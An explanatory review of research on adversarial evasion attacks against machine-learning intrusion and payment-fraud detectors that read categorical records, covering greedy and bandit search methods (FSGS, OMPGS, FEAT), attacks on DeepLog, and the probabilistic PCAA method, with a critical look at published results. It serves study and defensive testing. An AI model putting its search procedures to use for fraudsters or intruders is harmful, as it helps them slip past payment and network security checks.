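# Adversarial attacks on intrusion and payment-fraud detectors that use categorical records

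## Categorical records and the detectors that read them

Machine-learning classifiers screen card payments for fraud and network traffic for intrusions. Such a detector takes a record, which may be a table row or a short log, and returns a score. When the score passes a threshold, the operator blocks the payment or raises an alarm. Many fields in these records are categorical features, such as the network protocol, the type of security event, or the code for a merchant's line of business. The value of a categorical feature is one of a fixed set of labels with no natural order. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong label, which for a fraudster or an intruder is usually "harmless".

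Research on evasion developed around images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Tabular data has received less attention. In their systematic review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) gathered 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on models of tabular data, and found them spread across credit scoring, fraud, phishing and intrusion detection. Ideas from image research apply less well to categorical fields than to any other part of a table.

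### Three kinds of record

A network connection record summarises one exchange between two machines. NSL-KDD, a public benchmark for intrusion detection, gives each connection 41 features, three of which are categorical. The protocol is TCP, UDP or ICMP. The service is one of 70 labels, such as http or ftp. The flag is one of 11 codes for how the connection went, such as SF for a normal opening and closing or S0 for an opening request that got no reply. A record might contain (TCP, http, SF) along with numbers such as the duration and the bytes sent. Some of the numbers are aggregate features, which the operator computes from many records, such as the count of connections to the same machine in the last two seconds.

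In a sequence of security event logs, by contrast, every entry is a category and the only other information is the order. A recurring example in the literature is the Intrusion Prevention System (IPS) dataset, named after software that recognises hostile actions against a computer and blocks them. For *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) collected one day of these logs from 242,467 devices, which yielded 29,641 sequences. Each sequence has 20 steps, and each step holds one of 1,103 registered malicious actions, such as an attempt to exploit Apache Struts, a framework for web applications. Their classifier was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. It predicted the intruder's next action, either one of two especially dangerous actions or anything else, with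 96% accuracy.

A payment record mixes categorical and numerical values. An invented but ordinary example is (merchant code 5732, France, Android phone, €120), where 5732 stands for an electronics shop. The merchant code is a category, even though it is written as a number. Codes 7995 (betting) and 7996 (amusement parks and circuses) are adjacent, but that doesn't mean the two businesses attract similar fraud.

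### From categories to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so the labels must be converted first. One-hot encoding gives each possible value its own column, then puts a 1 in the column for the value that occurs and a 0 in the others. TCP becomes (1, 0, 0), UDP becomes (0, 1, 0) and ICMP becomes (0, 0, 1). The three categorical fields of NSL-KDD become 3 + 70 + 11 = 84 columns, which increases the record from 41 values to 122. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that the encoding adds many dimensions and leaves most of them at 0. An IPS sequence encoded this way has 22,060 columns, of which 20 contain a 1.

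An embedding, a vector that a neural network learns for each category, is more compact. In the IPS work, each of the 1,103 actions has a vector of 70 numbers, so a sequence takes 1,400 numbers. Training tends to give similar vectors to categories that play similar roles in the data, though this is not guaranteed for any particular pair.

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, write both encodings in one notation that is useful for describing attacks. Let b(i, j) equal 1 if feature i takes its j-th value and 0 otherwise, and let e(i, j) be the embedding of that value. The network receives the stacked products b(i, j)·e(i, j). To substitute one category for another, an attacker changes one b from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, with no intermediate values possible.

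### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access at all. A black-box attacker who can query the model learns much more from a numerical score than from "accepted" or "declined", because the score shows whether a change helped a little. Dyrmishi and colleagues also describe grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data but not the parameters.

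An attacker without access to the target can train a substitute model and prepare the attack on that, hoping it will transfer, meaning that it will also succeed against the target. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. They trained each target on 500 files and gave the attacker only 100 files for the substitute, with labels obtained by querying the target. Attacks prepared on the substitute got past the target only slightly less often than attacks prepared with full knowledge. However, the attacker knew which features the target used and what type of classifier it was, and her 100 files came from the same source as the target's training data. The features were also keyword counts, not categories. Still, the experiment suggests that keeping a model's parameters secret is not a sufficient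 defence on its own.

Attacks also differ in where they make their changes. The feature space is the table of values that a classifier reads, and the problem space is the real traffic, transactions or files from which those values are computed. An algorithm can write any label into any cell of a table, but an intruder has to send packets that produce that label and still carry out the intrusion. In their PDF work, Biggio and colleagues allowed their attack to raise keyword counts but never to lower them, because adding an embedded object to a PDF is easy, while removing one without corrupting the file is difficult. This worked because keyword counts are simple to translate back into a file. They note that some other features, such as counts of short byte sequences, have no easy translation back.

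A domain constraint is a rule that every real record must obey. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort these rules by what they forbid. Some forbid the attacker from changing a field, such as a date of birth. Others restrict a single field to legal values, such as requiring a group of one-hot columns to contain a single 1. Others relate several fields, such as requiring a total to equal the sum of its parts. An attack that ignores these rules may change the classifier's output with a record that could never occur, or that a simple validity check would reject.

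### Why categories are exploitable

A payment of €101 is close to a payment of €100, so a designer can ask that the detector's score hardly differ between them. Merchant codes have no such order, so the designer can't ask the same for them. Under one-hot encoding, any two different values of a field lie exactly √2 apart, so swapping a grocery for a pharmacy counts as the same distance as swapping it for a casino. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) illustrate this with a toy fraud detector that takes only an amount and a device. They ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, a question with no sensible answer.

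Every change to a categorical record is therefore a jump. Wang and colleagues describe modifying a single attribute as potentially "a big leap in the discrete feature space", and embeddings do not solve the problem. They compare it to language models, where two synonyms can have vectors so different that they are not even neighbours. A detector can be stable under small changes to its 1,400 input numbers and still change its answer when one step in the log becomes a different event, because the new event's vector may be far from the old one. Many swaps will leave the score about where it was, and some will make the record look more suspicious, but the attacker can choose which swap to make.

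A network adjusts a category's embedding only when that category appears in training, so the vector for a rare merchant code or event rests on few examples. Combinations of categories are covered even less well. The IPS training set has 21,214 sequences containing about 403,000 pairs of neighbouring events, while its 1,103 possible actions allow about 1.2 million ordered pairs, so at least two thirds of the possible pairs never appear in training. Biggio and colleagues point out that where there is almost no data, training does not constrain the classifier's output. They warn that an attack in such a region may look good on a substitute model but fail against the real one, so an attacker with limited knowledge does better to imitate common legitimate records. Rare values are therefore most useful to an attacker who can query the target and see how it responds.

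Adversarial attacks on these detectors matter mainly because outsiders, rather than the defender, choose some of the values in the records. The buyer's side of a payment determines which device it comes from, and an intruder chooses each action from many options. Much of the disagreement about the threat is over how many fields an outsider really controls and how much effort or money that control takes, both of which differ between networks and payments.

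### The attack problem

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, give the standard statement. Take a classifier f, a record x with n categorical features, and its correct label y. The attacker looks for a changed record x′ that solves

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′ in S(x), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ ε.

L is the loss that training minimizes, and it is large when the model assigns low probability to the correct label. S(x) is the set of allowed records. The l0 distance, ‖x′ − x‖₀, is the number of features on which x′ and x differ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest number of features that the attack may change in one record. If a fraudster changes only the country and the device of a payment, the l0 distance is 2, whatever the new values are.

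Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked records whose predicted label becomes wrong within the budget. This rate depends on which records the experimenter attacked. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the success rate and the accuracy that remains under attack add up to one only if the attacker started from records that the model classified correctly. A detector with 96% accuracy misclassifies 4 records in 100 without any attack, and counting those errors as successes would overstate the attack's effect.

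The number of changed fields is a crude measure of how minor a change is. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". The l0 distance is only 1, but the applicant is now a worse risk, and a model that rejects the application is right to do so. One response is to require that an attack preserve the meaning of the record. Kireev and colleagues reject this requirement for tables, arguing that an attack is a threat if the fraudster can make the change, afford it and get through, even if the meaning changes. This seems right for payments, since a purchase on a stolen card is fraud whatever device is used. It is less clear for event logs, because an intruder who replaces the step that broke into the server with a harmless one has abandoned the intrusion rather than evaded detection. Wang and colleagues leave the question for later work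 because rules to preserve function depend on the application and can be added as further limits on the allowed changes. In the notation above, all such limits belong in S(x), and a success rate means little without knowing which ones the experimenter included.

### Why gradient steps from images do not carry over

The fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack on images, uses the gradient of the loss to shift every input number by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose the protocol field is TCP, encoded as (1, 0, 0), and the gradient favours less TCP and more of the other two protocols. A shift of 0.1 gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Rounding this to the nearest legal value restores (1, 0, 0) and undoes the attack. Without rounding, the model receives an input that no traffic could produce, because a connection has only one protocol. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold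 Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* illustrates this problem on Adult, a table of census records, where the method produces rows that lie outside the distribution of the real ones.

Taking a bigger step does not help much, because a gradient describes the slope at the starting point. An attacker on images can take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, and every intermediate image is valid. There are no valid values between TCP and UDP, so the attacker has to jump from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) using the gradient measured at the start. If the loss curves in between, the predicted change in loss may be wrong in size or even in sign.

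Gradients are also hard to use when the detector represents events as embeddings. A small step from one event's vector lands at a point that matches no event, so the attacker must then look for a real event nearby. Wang and colleagues observe that attacks of this kind on text are not guaranteed to succeed, since the nearest real word may be far away and the gradient is a good guide only close to the original. Gradients can still suggest which switches are worth trying, and several attacks on categorical records use them in that way.

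### How large the search is

Without a gradient to follow, an attacker can instead try every possible record. An IPS sequence has 20 positions, and each can change to any of 1,102 other actions. The number of records that differ from the original in exactly k positions is therefore C(20, k) × 1,102ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 20.

| Positions changed | Ways to choose them | Candidate records |
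|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,040 |
| 2 | 190 | about 231 million |
| 5 | 15,504 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

A machine that scored a million records a second would need under four minutes to score all the two-change candidates and about 800,000 years to score all the five-change candidates. Wang et al. and Bao et al. both class the general problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance exactly in a reasonable time as the records grow.

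This count overstates the attacker's difficulty because it measures the work of finding the best attack with certainty. An attacker needs only one candidate that works, and there may be a great many of them. The count also depends heavily on the kind of record. The three categorical fields of an NSL-KDD connection allow only 3 × 70 × 11 = 2,310 combinations, which a laptop can try in moments. For records this short, the size of the search offers no protection, so security depends on how many of those combinations describe a connection that could exist and would still serve the intruder.

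Published descriptions of the IPS dataset differ. Bao and colleagues describe it as 242,467 reports of network attacks, each labelled with one of three threat levels (common, intermediate and urgent), and Xu and colleagues also give it 242,467 instances. In the paper that introduced the data, 242,467 is the number of devices, there are 29,641 sequences, and the three classes are predictions of the next action. The original account is probably safer to rely on. Xu and colleagues explain that they ran no defence tests on IPS because it has no more than 1,000 samples, and 1,000 is the number of sequences that Wang and colleagues set aside for attack. The choice of description doesn't change the number of candidates, which depends only on the 20 positions and the 1,103 actions, but it does change what a successful attack means. On the original account, a wrong label leaves a security analyst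 preparing for the wrong next move, which is a real harm but not the same as an intrusion passing as harmless.

Views differ on how serious this threat is. One is that changing a few categories is enough to defeat a detector, and that an attacker can find those changes without special knowledge of the application. A second is that network rules limit which attacks are possible, because most of the records an algorithm might propose don't correspond to any traffic an intruder could send. A third is that the number of changed fields matters less than what the changes cost the attacker and what the fraud would bring in.

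## The view that a few changed categories defeat a detector

An analyst who writes rules for which log events could replace which others has to understand the intrusion, the software it exploits and the network it crosses. Bao and colleagues argue that these differ so much between incidents that someone would have to investigate each kind separately before writing its rules. The analyst can't write rules for a previously unseen attack, because nobody yet knows what the intruder needs to do. Bao and colleagues therefore leave the rules out and let their test replace any category with any other, subject only to a perturbation budget.

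Testing without rules about which records are realistic is convenient, and it also gives more assurance than testing with them. Dropping a rule can only enlarge the set of records that the attacker may submit. If no record in the enlarged set fools the detector, then no realistic record within the budget fools it either, whatever the true rules are. A test with rules gives less assurance because a rule can be wrong. For example, if an analyst forbids replacing one login event with another because no known intrusion does it, the test will miss every attack that depends on that replacement.

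Leaving out the rules also makes it easier for outsiders to run the test. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) designed a testing service on this principle in *AdvCat*. A detector's owner replaces the category names with integers, provides some test records and lets the service query the model for labels and confidence scores. The owner never reveals what the categories mean or how the model works. An owner who has rules can still add them by limiting which features the search may modify.

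The methods grew out of work on text, where each word or character is a category. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, reduced one type of text classifier to random guessing by changing five characters. Whether a few changes do as much damage to a security detector depends partly on how well an algorithm can search for them.

### Greedy search

Forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS) adds one change per round, which avoids examining every combination of five changes. It needs only the detector's scores. It tracks the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label. The margin is negative while the detector is right and reaches zero when the label is about to flip.

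In an invented example, the correct label for an IPS sequence scores 0.70 and the best wrong label scores 0.20, a margin of −0.50. In the first round, FSGS tries every substitute event at each of the 20 positions. The best replacement, at step 12, raises the margin to −0.30. In the second round, FSGS tries every substitute at the other 19 positions, both with and without the change at step 12. If replacing steps 4 and 12 together raises the margin to +0.05, the detector's label is wrong and the search stops. Otherwise, the search continues until it reaches the budget or time limit.

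FSGS retests earlier changes because one that helped at first may hinder the attack later. This requires many queries, since each new change doubles the number of subsets of earlier changes to combine with the next candidate. For a record with n features and m possible values per feature, a round that starts with t features selected takes (n − t) × m × 2ᵗ queries. On IPS, that is about 22,000 queries in the first round and 282,000 in the fifth. All five rounds take about 576,000, a tiny fraction of what an exhaustive search would need.

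### Shortening the list with gradients

Wang and colleagues proposed a version that needs less computation, orthogonal matching pursuit-based greedy search (OMPGS), for an attacker with white-box access. It treats the zeros and ones that encode the record as if they could take fractional values, then computes the gradient, which is how steeply the wrong label's score would respond to each. The search tries only the few candidate changes with the steepest response, making each one in full and comparing the detector's real scores. A misleading gradient can therefore cause the search to miss a good candidate, but it can't by itself make a useless change look successful.

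If OMPGS keeps L candidates, a round that follows t earlier changes takes about L × 2ᵗ queries. With ten candidates, five rounds take 310 queries. The number of queries still doubles each round because OMPGS combines each candidate with every subset of the earlier changes.

FEAT, the method that Bao and colleagues introduced, removes the doubling by borrowing from the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, traditionally called arms. The gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls between machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untested. In FEAT, each feature is an arm, changing the feature is a pull, and the payout is the resulting margin plus a constant that keeps it from being negative. The search runs as follows:

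1. Compute the gradient for each feature and keep the L features with the largest.
2. Change each of these once and record its payout.
3. Give each feature a score, change the feature with the highest score, and update its record of payouts. Repeat this for a fixed number of pulls, τ.
4. Recompute the gradients on the altered record and begin again, unless the search has reached its budget or time limit.

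The score in step 3 is

average payout + √(α · v · log t / k) + (log t) / k,

where t is the number of pulls so far, k is how often the search has tried this feature, and v is the variance of its payouts. The last two terms are a bonus for features with few trials, and the tester sets α to make part of that bonus larger or smaller. This part matters on IPS. When Bao and colleagues set α to 0, FEAT's success rate at a budget of 5 fell from 0.92 to 0.81 and the average number of queries rose from 111 to 352.

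### The results on intrusion logs

Bao and colleagues compared the attack methods on the IPS dataset, allowing each attack to change up to five features and run for up to 1,000 seconds per record. FEAT-B, a variant of FEAT, picks features at random, so it doesn't need gradients.

| Search | Access it needs | Queries by formula | Average queries | Average seconds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
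| FSGS | scores | Σ (n − t) · m · 2ᵗ | 37,000 | 136 | 0.80 |
| FEAT-B | scores | L · m + T | 2,500 | 19.5 | 0.74 |
| OMPGS | scores and gradients | Σ L · 2ᵗ | 127 | 1.99 | 0.77 |
| FEAT | scores and gradients | (L · m + τ) · T | 111 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

These figures should worry a defender who relied on the number of combinations for protection. FEAT needed about a third of a second per record. It also did well on very different kinds of data. On 5,000 yes-or-no signatures of Windows malware, it reached 0.91 with a budget of 14, using 5,923 queries compared with 213,256 for FSGS. The attack needed no adjustment between event logs and malware signatures, which is good evidence that the method is general.

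FSGS did worse than FEAT on IPS even though it searches far more thoroughly, and the time limit may be responsible. At the average speed in the table, FSGS would need about 1,080 seconds to complete four rounds, so it could easily run out of time on a record that required four or five changes. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, FSGS had 3,600 seconds per record and fooled a standard LSTM on every attacked IPS sequence, with an average of one change. The two classifiers evidently differed, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, it seems safer to credit FEAT with speed than with an ability to find attacks that a longer search would miss.

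The query counts also seem too low. By the formula, FEAT tries every possible value of the features it keeps, and IPS has 1,103 values per position, so a single feature should take about ten times the 111 queries in the table. A batch of candidate records may be counted as one query, or gradients may help choose the values as well as the features. The running times show that FEAT is fast either way, but an attacker who had to submit candidates one at a time might need many more than 111 queries.

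FEAT needs the gradients of the model under attack and a numerical score for every candidate, which an outside attacker is unlikely to have. Bao and colleagues leave attacks that use only the final label for later work. FEAT-B, which had a success rate of 0.74 on IPS, better indicates what an attacker with only scores could do. These requirements matter less when owners test their own detectors, because they have full access.

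### What the guarantees promise

Greedy search can miss changes that have a much larger effect together than separately. Suppose that replacing either of two events raises the wrong label's score by 0.1, but replacing both raises it by 0.4. The search may instead choose a third event because replacing it alone raises the score by 0.15.

The theory of submodular functions describes how far greedy search can fall short of the best attack. An objective is submodular if a change adds less when other changes are already in place. If the objective is submodular and adding options never lowers it, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of changes. Adding options never lowers an attack's objective, because the attacker can leave a permitted change unused, but neural networks generally aren't submodular.

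Wang and colleagues show that attacks on a sufficiently smooth network satisfy a weaker condition, called weak submodularity. For any group of changes, we can add up the gains from making each change separately and divide by the gain from making them all together. The submodularity ratio, γ, is the lowest result over all groups and starting points. The pair above gives 0.2/0.4, so γ is at most 0.5. The guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 39% when γ is 0.5 and under 10% when γ is 0.1.

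If the best five-change attack would give the wrong label a score of 0.9, a guarantee of 39% assures the attacker of only 0.35, which may not exceed the correct label's score. The theorem by Orsini and colleagues limits how far FSGS can fall short of the best attack but doesn't show that FSGS will find it, although they describe their assessment as "provably optimal".

The gap weakens the argument for testing without rules. That argument holds only if no record within the budget fools the detector, but a failed greedy search shows only that one search found nothing. This isn't a problem for a budget of 1, because FSGS tries every possible change in its first round. For larger budgets, *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) offers a stronger alternative. It treats the permitted changes as steps in a graph and uses A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm,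 to find an attack of the lowest possible cost. To keep the search efficient without losing this guarantee, the tester needs white-box access and a way to compute the classifier's robustness in a continuous version of the problem, which is not available for every model.

FEAT has a different kind of guarantee, a bound on the total reward that the search can expect to lose by trying inferior features. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. The proof assumes that each feature's rewards follow a stable distribution, but in an attack they can drift, because every change alters the record that the next change acts on. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for this case. They report that for the ten most sensitive features, rewards varied by less than 1% of their average over a few consecutive rounds. These measurements, rather than the theorem, make it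 plausible that the method works in practice.

### What makes a detector easy to attack

The same theory suggests that some classifiers are easier to attack than others. A smoother network has a higher lower bound on γ, so greedy search is guaranteed to come closer to the best attack. Wang and colleagues tested this with several versions of the IPS classifier. In one, they forced all the parameters to be positive, which makes the attack objective fully submodular. OMPGS, keeping two candidates per round, needed an average of 2.12 changes to fool the standard LSTM and 1.01 to fool the positive version. The restriction also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96% to 89%.

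This is consistent with designers usually wanting a smooth classifier for robustness, because "attackable" in this theory means that an efficient search can come close to the best attack, however damaging that attack is. FSGS needed an average of one change on both versions, so a single substitution was enough in either case, but it was harder for OMPGS to find on the standard version. Making a network less smooth may therefore hide its weaknesses from one kind of search without removing them.

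In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (2022), Bao, Han and colleagues went on to study the causes of vulnerability. They combined an information-theoretic analysis of the risk with a greedy-search method for certifying robustness, which means showing that no permitted change alters the label. According to the later paper on FEAT, the main lesson of this work is that a detector is vulnerable when its output depends heavily on a few sensitive features.

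IPS is an extreme example. In the FEAT experiments, Bao and colleagues measured the average shift in the classifier's confidence when they changed a single feature. In IPS, feature 19 had an average shift above 0.5, while every other feature stayed below 0.2. They conclude that changing feature 19 alone can be enough for a successful attack. No single feature stood out in the malware signatures, where the average shifts for all 5,000 features were between 0.435 and 0.502.

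Feature 19 may have an innocent explanation. If the numbering starts from zero, as it often does in code, this is the last of the 20 steps. If the classifier predicts the intruder's next action, as in the original account of IPS, the latest action is a natural clue. An intruder who has just done something different may well do something different next. Some of the "successful" attacks would then be correct responses to a changed history, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish these from real errors.

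### DeepLog

Orsini and colleagues tested DeepLog, a detector published in 2017 that other researchers had proposed for practical use. It is an LSTM trained only on logs of normal activity. It reads a short window of log entries and predicts the next one. If the real entry is not among its K most likely predictions, DeepLog marks the window as abnormal, and a single abnormal window is enough to flag the whole session. Orsini and colleagues tried K = 1 and K = 9.

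They used two datasets. HDFS contains logs of data-processing jobs on more than 200 rented Amazon machines, and they tested DeepLog on 553,366 normal and 15,200 abnormal sessions. IPS had about 5,000 test sessions. The attack could change up to 5 of the 10 entries in a window and had 60 seconds to search. It used only DeepLog's outputs and searched with either FSGS, a faster variant that examines a random selection of features in each round, or a bandit method that doesn't use gradients.

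In whole-session tests on HDFS, the experimenters altered either 30% or 60% of the windows in each session. With FSGS, the share of abnormal sessions that DeepLog detected fell to zero at both levels and for both values of K. The bandit search was slightly weaker, and DeepLog still caught 2.6% of abnormal sessions with K = 9 and 30% of the windows altered.

DeepLog was not a strong detector even before the attack. It caught 63% of the abnormal sessions with K = 1 and 55% with K = 9. With K = 1, it also flagged 31% of the normal sessions, which would mean more than 170,000 false alarms on this test set. With K = 9, false alarms fell to about 700, but DeepLog missed about 6,800 of the 15,200 abnormal sessions. Also, HDFS records data-processing jobs, so an abnormal session there need not be an intrusion.

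On HDFS, FSGS also caused DeepLog to flag every normal session as abnormal. Orsini and colleagues count this as further loss of performance, which is fair if the question is whether the model is stable. It doesn't help an intruder evade detection, although someone might use it to overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

The results for single windows have the same problem. For K = 9, FSGS reduced accuracy from 0.99 to zero on HDFS and from 0.95 to 0.0024 on IPS. But accuracy here measures how often DeepLog predicted the next entry correctly. DeepLog marks a window as abnormal when it predicts wrongly, so a successful attack on a window raises an alarm. IPS has no labels for normal and abnormal sessions, and the experimenters ran only the window test on it. The session-level detection rate on HDFS is therefore the only DeepLog result that directly measures evasion.

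Even that figure depends on whether the changes to different windows are consistent with one another. Neighbouring windows share most of their entries, so editing one entry in a real log would alter many windows, and an edit that makes one window look normal could make the next look strange. Orsini and colleagues describe selecting and modifying windows, but they don't say whether they carried each change over to the overlapping windows. If they didn't, the altered windows might not correspond to any single log, and the total loss of detection would overstate what an intruder who controlled the log could achieve.

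### Which errors would help an intruder

The IPS and DeepLog experiments both used untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. If the IPS labels are threat levels, as Bao and colleagues describe them, an intruder wants an urgent report to look common. But making a common report look urgent also counts as a success, even though it would draw analysts' attention sooner. Every successful attack on a report that starts at "common" raises its threat level.

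A defender therefore can't tell from the success rate of 0.92 how often an intruder would benefit. Bao and colleagues don't break the rate down by direction, and the split could be very uneven if the classifier tends to err towards one label. They also calculate the rate over all test records, including the roughly 8% that the classifier got wrong before any attack. If those count as successes, excluding them lowers the rate only to about 0.91, so the direction of the errors is a much bigger uncertainty.

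The IPS experiment by Wang and colleagues accepts any wrong label, but the algorithms don't require this, and the paper defines the general attack problem with a particular target label. A tester could run FSGS or FEAT on the urgent reports alone and count only those that end up as "common". The success rate would probably be lower, because the search would have one acceptable outcome instead of two, but the published figures are not enough to calculate how much lower.

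A separate problem is that the attack can substitute any event for any other. Since every IPS event is a malicious action, the attack replaces one recognised intrusion step with another. An intruder whose plan relies on a flaw in Apache Struts can't always switch to exploiting a different product, because the target may not run it. Some replacements will do the same job as the original step, but the search can't identify them and picks whichever replacement changes the score most.

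Orsini and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the intruder edits the log and leaves the actions as they were. They suggest that an intruder could do this by intercepting logs in transit or compromising the machines that store them. Any substitution is then technically possible, and the edited log needn't describe a workable intrusion. But an intruder with that much control has already defeated a good part of the defence, and could delete the incriminating entries or copy in a stretch of normal activity without an optimisation algorithm. Careful edits might still be worth the trouble if missing entries would cause suspicion, but this scenario is much narrower than the claim that anyone who can choose a few categories can evade the detector.

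The size of the budget also matters. Five changes make up a quarter of an IPS sequence and half of a DeepLog window, and an intruder who can rewrite half of the evidence can be expected to fool most detectors. Wang and colleagues' finding that one change in 20 was enough on average is better support for the view, although it is subject to the same doubts about which changes are possible and which errors are useful.

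A detector that passed a test without rules would offer strong assurance, at least where the search was complete. The detectors in these studies failed, and a failure is harder to interpret. It may come from a substitution that an intruder could already make or from one that could never occur, and the owner has to find out which before deciding how much to spend on a repair. Testing without rules therefore postpones the need for expert knowledge, though it may also reduce it, since an expert can review the successful attacks instead of writing rules for every conceivable one. Some rules may also be less fragile than Bao and colleagues suggest. For example, a rule about how a network protocol works applies to new intrusions as much as to old ones.

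### How far the results carry over

The measurements come from small, outdated models. DeepLog is nine years old, and the IPS classifiers are LSTMs from papers published between 2020 and 2023. Success rates depend on the model and the data, so these shouldn't be read as estimates for a detector installed in 2026. Changed categories are still a concern for models other than LSTMs, because a category changes in a jump and may carry a lot of weight.

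The evidence also comes from a narrow set of researchers and data. Hongyan Bao, Yufei Han and Xiangliang Zhang all contributed to the papers on OMPGS, AdvCat and FEAT, and all three papers use the IPS data, which a security company collected. Agreement between these experiments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups on different networks would be, though the overlap is no reason to distrust the experiments themselves. Xu and colleagues, a separate group, developed an attack that turns the discrete search into a continuous problem.

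*Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), a more recent paper from the original group of researchers, proposes a measure of robustness that a tester can compute without running an attack. The measure is based on the sensitivity of each feature and the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. It would avoid the computation needed to search for attacks and the worry that a better algorithm might have found more. It would still not show whether an intruder can change the sensitive features.

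## How gradient methods choose which categories to change

A protocol field can't hold a value halfway between TCP and UDP, but the probability of writing UDP there can change gradually. An attacker can raise that probability from 10% to 20% and measure how the detector's average loss changes. Xu and colleagues based Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack (PCAA) on this idea. PCAA uses gradients to find a good distribution over records, then draws actual records from it.

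### Searching over probabilities

PCAA gives each feature a probability for every category it could take. For an IPS sequence, that means 1,103 probabilities at each of 20 positions. The attack looks for the set of probabilities, π, that solves

maximise E[L(f(x′), y)] over π, subject to P(‖x′ − x‖₀ > ε) ≤ δ,

where x′ is a record drawn from π and δ is a small tolerance. In words, a typical draw should give the detector a high loss, and few draws should change more features than the budget allows.

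Working with averages lets the search respond to replacements whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Greedy search may miss the pair described earlier, which raises the wrong label's score by 0.4 together, because each replacement alone adds only 0.1 and a third adds 0.15. If PCAA makes the paired replacements with probabilities q₁ and q₂, their expected gain is 0.1q₁ + 0.1q₂ + 0.2q₁q₂. The benefit of increasing q₁ is 0.1 + 0.2q₂, which exceeds 0.15 once q₂ passes 0.25. Gradient ascent may still settle on the weaker option, and Xu and colleagues do not prove that it finds the best attack.

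PCAA draws each feature independently, so it can produce records that break a rule linking two fields. Suppose http must run over TCP. If the search gives http and UDP each a probability of one half, a quarter of its draws will combine them. An attacker can exclude a forbidden category by giving it zero probability, but has to filter out forbidden combinations after drawing them.

### Limiting the number of changes

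The number of changed features is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues replace it with cross-entropy, which for each feature is −ln p, where p is the probability of keeping the original category. This value is zero when the feature always stays the same and grows as a change becomes more likely. PCAA adds these values over all features and subtracts a penalty from its objective when the sum exceeds a threshold, ζ.

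Here is an example with three features:

| Feature | Chance of keeping it, p | Chance of changing it, 1 − p | Cross-entropy, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Service | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Flag | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | 1.53 |

The expected number of changes is 1.0. The chance of no change is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22. The chance of exactly one change is about 0.58, and the chance of two or more is about 0.20.

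Since 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, the cross-entropy sum is an upper bound on the expected number of changes. By Markov's inequality, a count with an average of m reaches k or more with probability at most m/k. An attack exceeds a budget of one by making two or more changes, so with a cross-entropy sum of 1.53, the chance of this is at most 1.53/2, or about 0.77.

The bound is valid but loose, as the true chance is 0.20. It is loosest when the search is almost certain to change a feature. If p is 0.01, the feature adds 0.99 to the expected number of changes but 4.6 to the cross-entropy. The penalty therefore steers the search away from near-certain changes, even when the budget allows them. This may be why Xu and colleagues try several values of ζ for each record and check the true number of changes after sampling.

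### Getting a gradient through a random draw

A random draw blocks the gradient, because slightly raising the probability of UDP usually leaves the drawn category unchanged and occasionally switches it outright. PCAA avoids this problem by using Gumbel-Softmax, a standard technique for training neural networks that make discrete choices.

The technique starts from an exact way of drawing a category, which *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) states concisely. Take the logarithm of each category's probability, add a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and choose the category with the largest total. Each category then comes up with exactly its intended probability. All the randomness is now in the added noise, and the only step without a useful gradient is choosing the largest total. Gumbel-Softmax replaces that step with a weighted mixture:

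x′(i, j) = exp((ln π(i, j) + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((ln π(i, k) + gₖ)/τ),

where g is the noise and τ, the temperature, controls how close the mixture is to a single category.

Suppose TCP, UDP and ICMP have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.9 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.16, 0.29 and −2.60, so the exact method chooses UDP. With a temperature of 1, Gumbel-Softmax returns (0.38, 0.59, 0.03). With a temperature of 0.1, it returns (0.01, 0.99, 0.00), which is nearly a real record. A high temperature gives steadier gradients, but they describe the detector's response to mixtures that no traffic could produce.

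The full attack runs as follows:

1. Choose starting probabilities for every feature.
2. Draw several sets of noise, form a mixed record from each, and average the gradients of the detector's loss.
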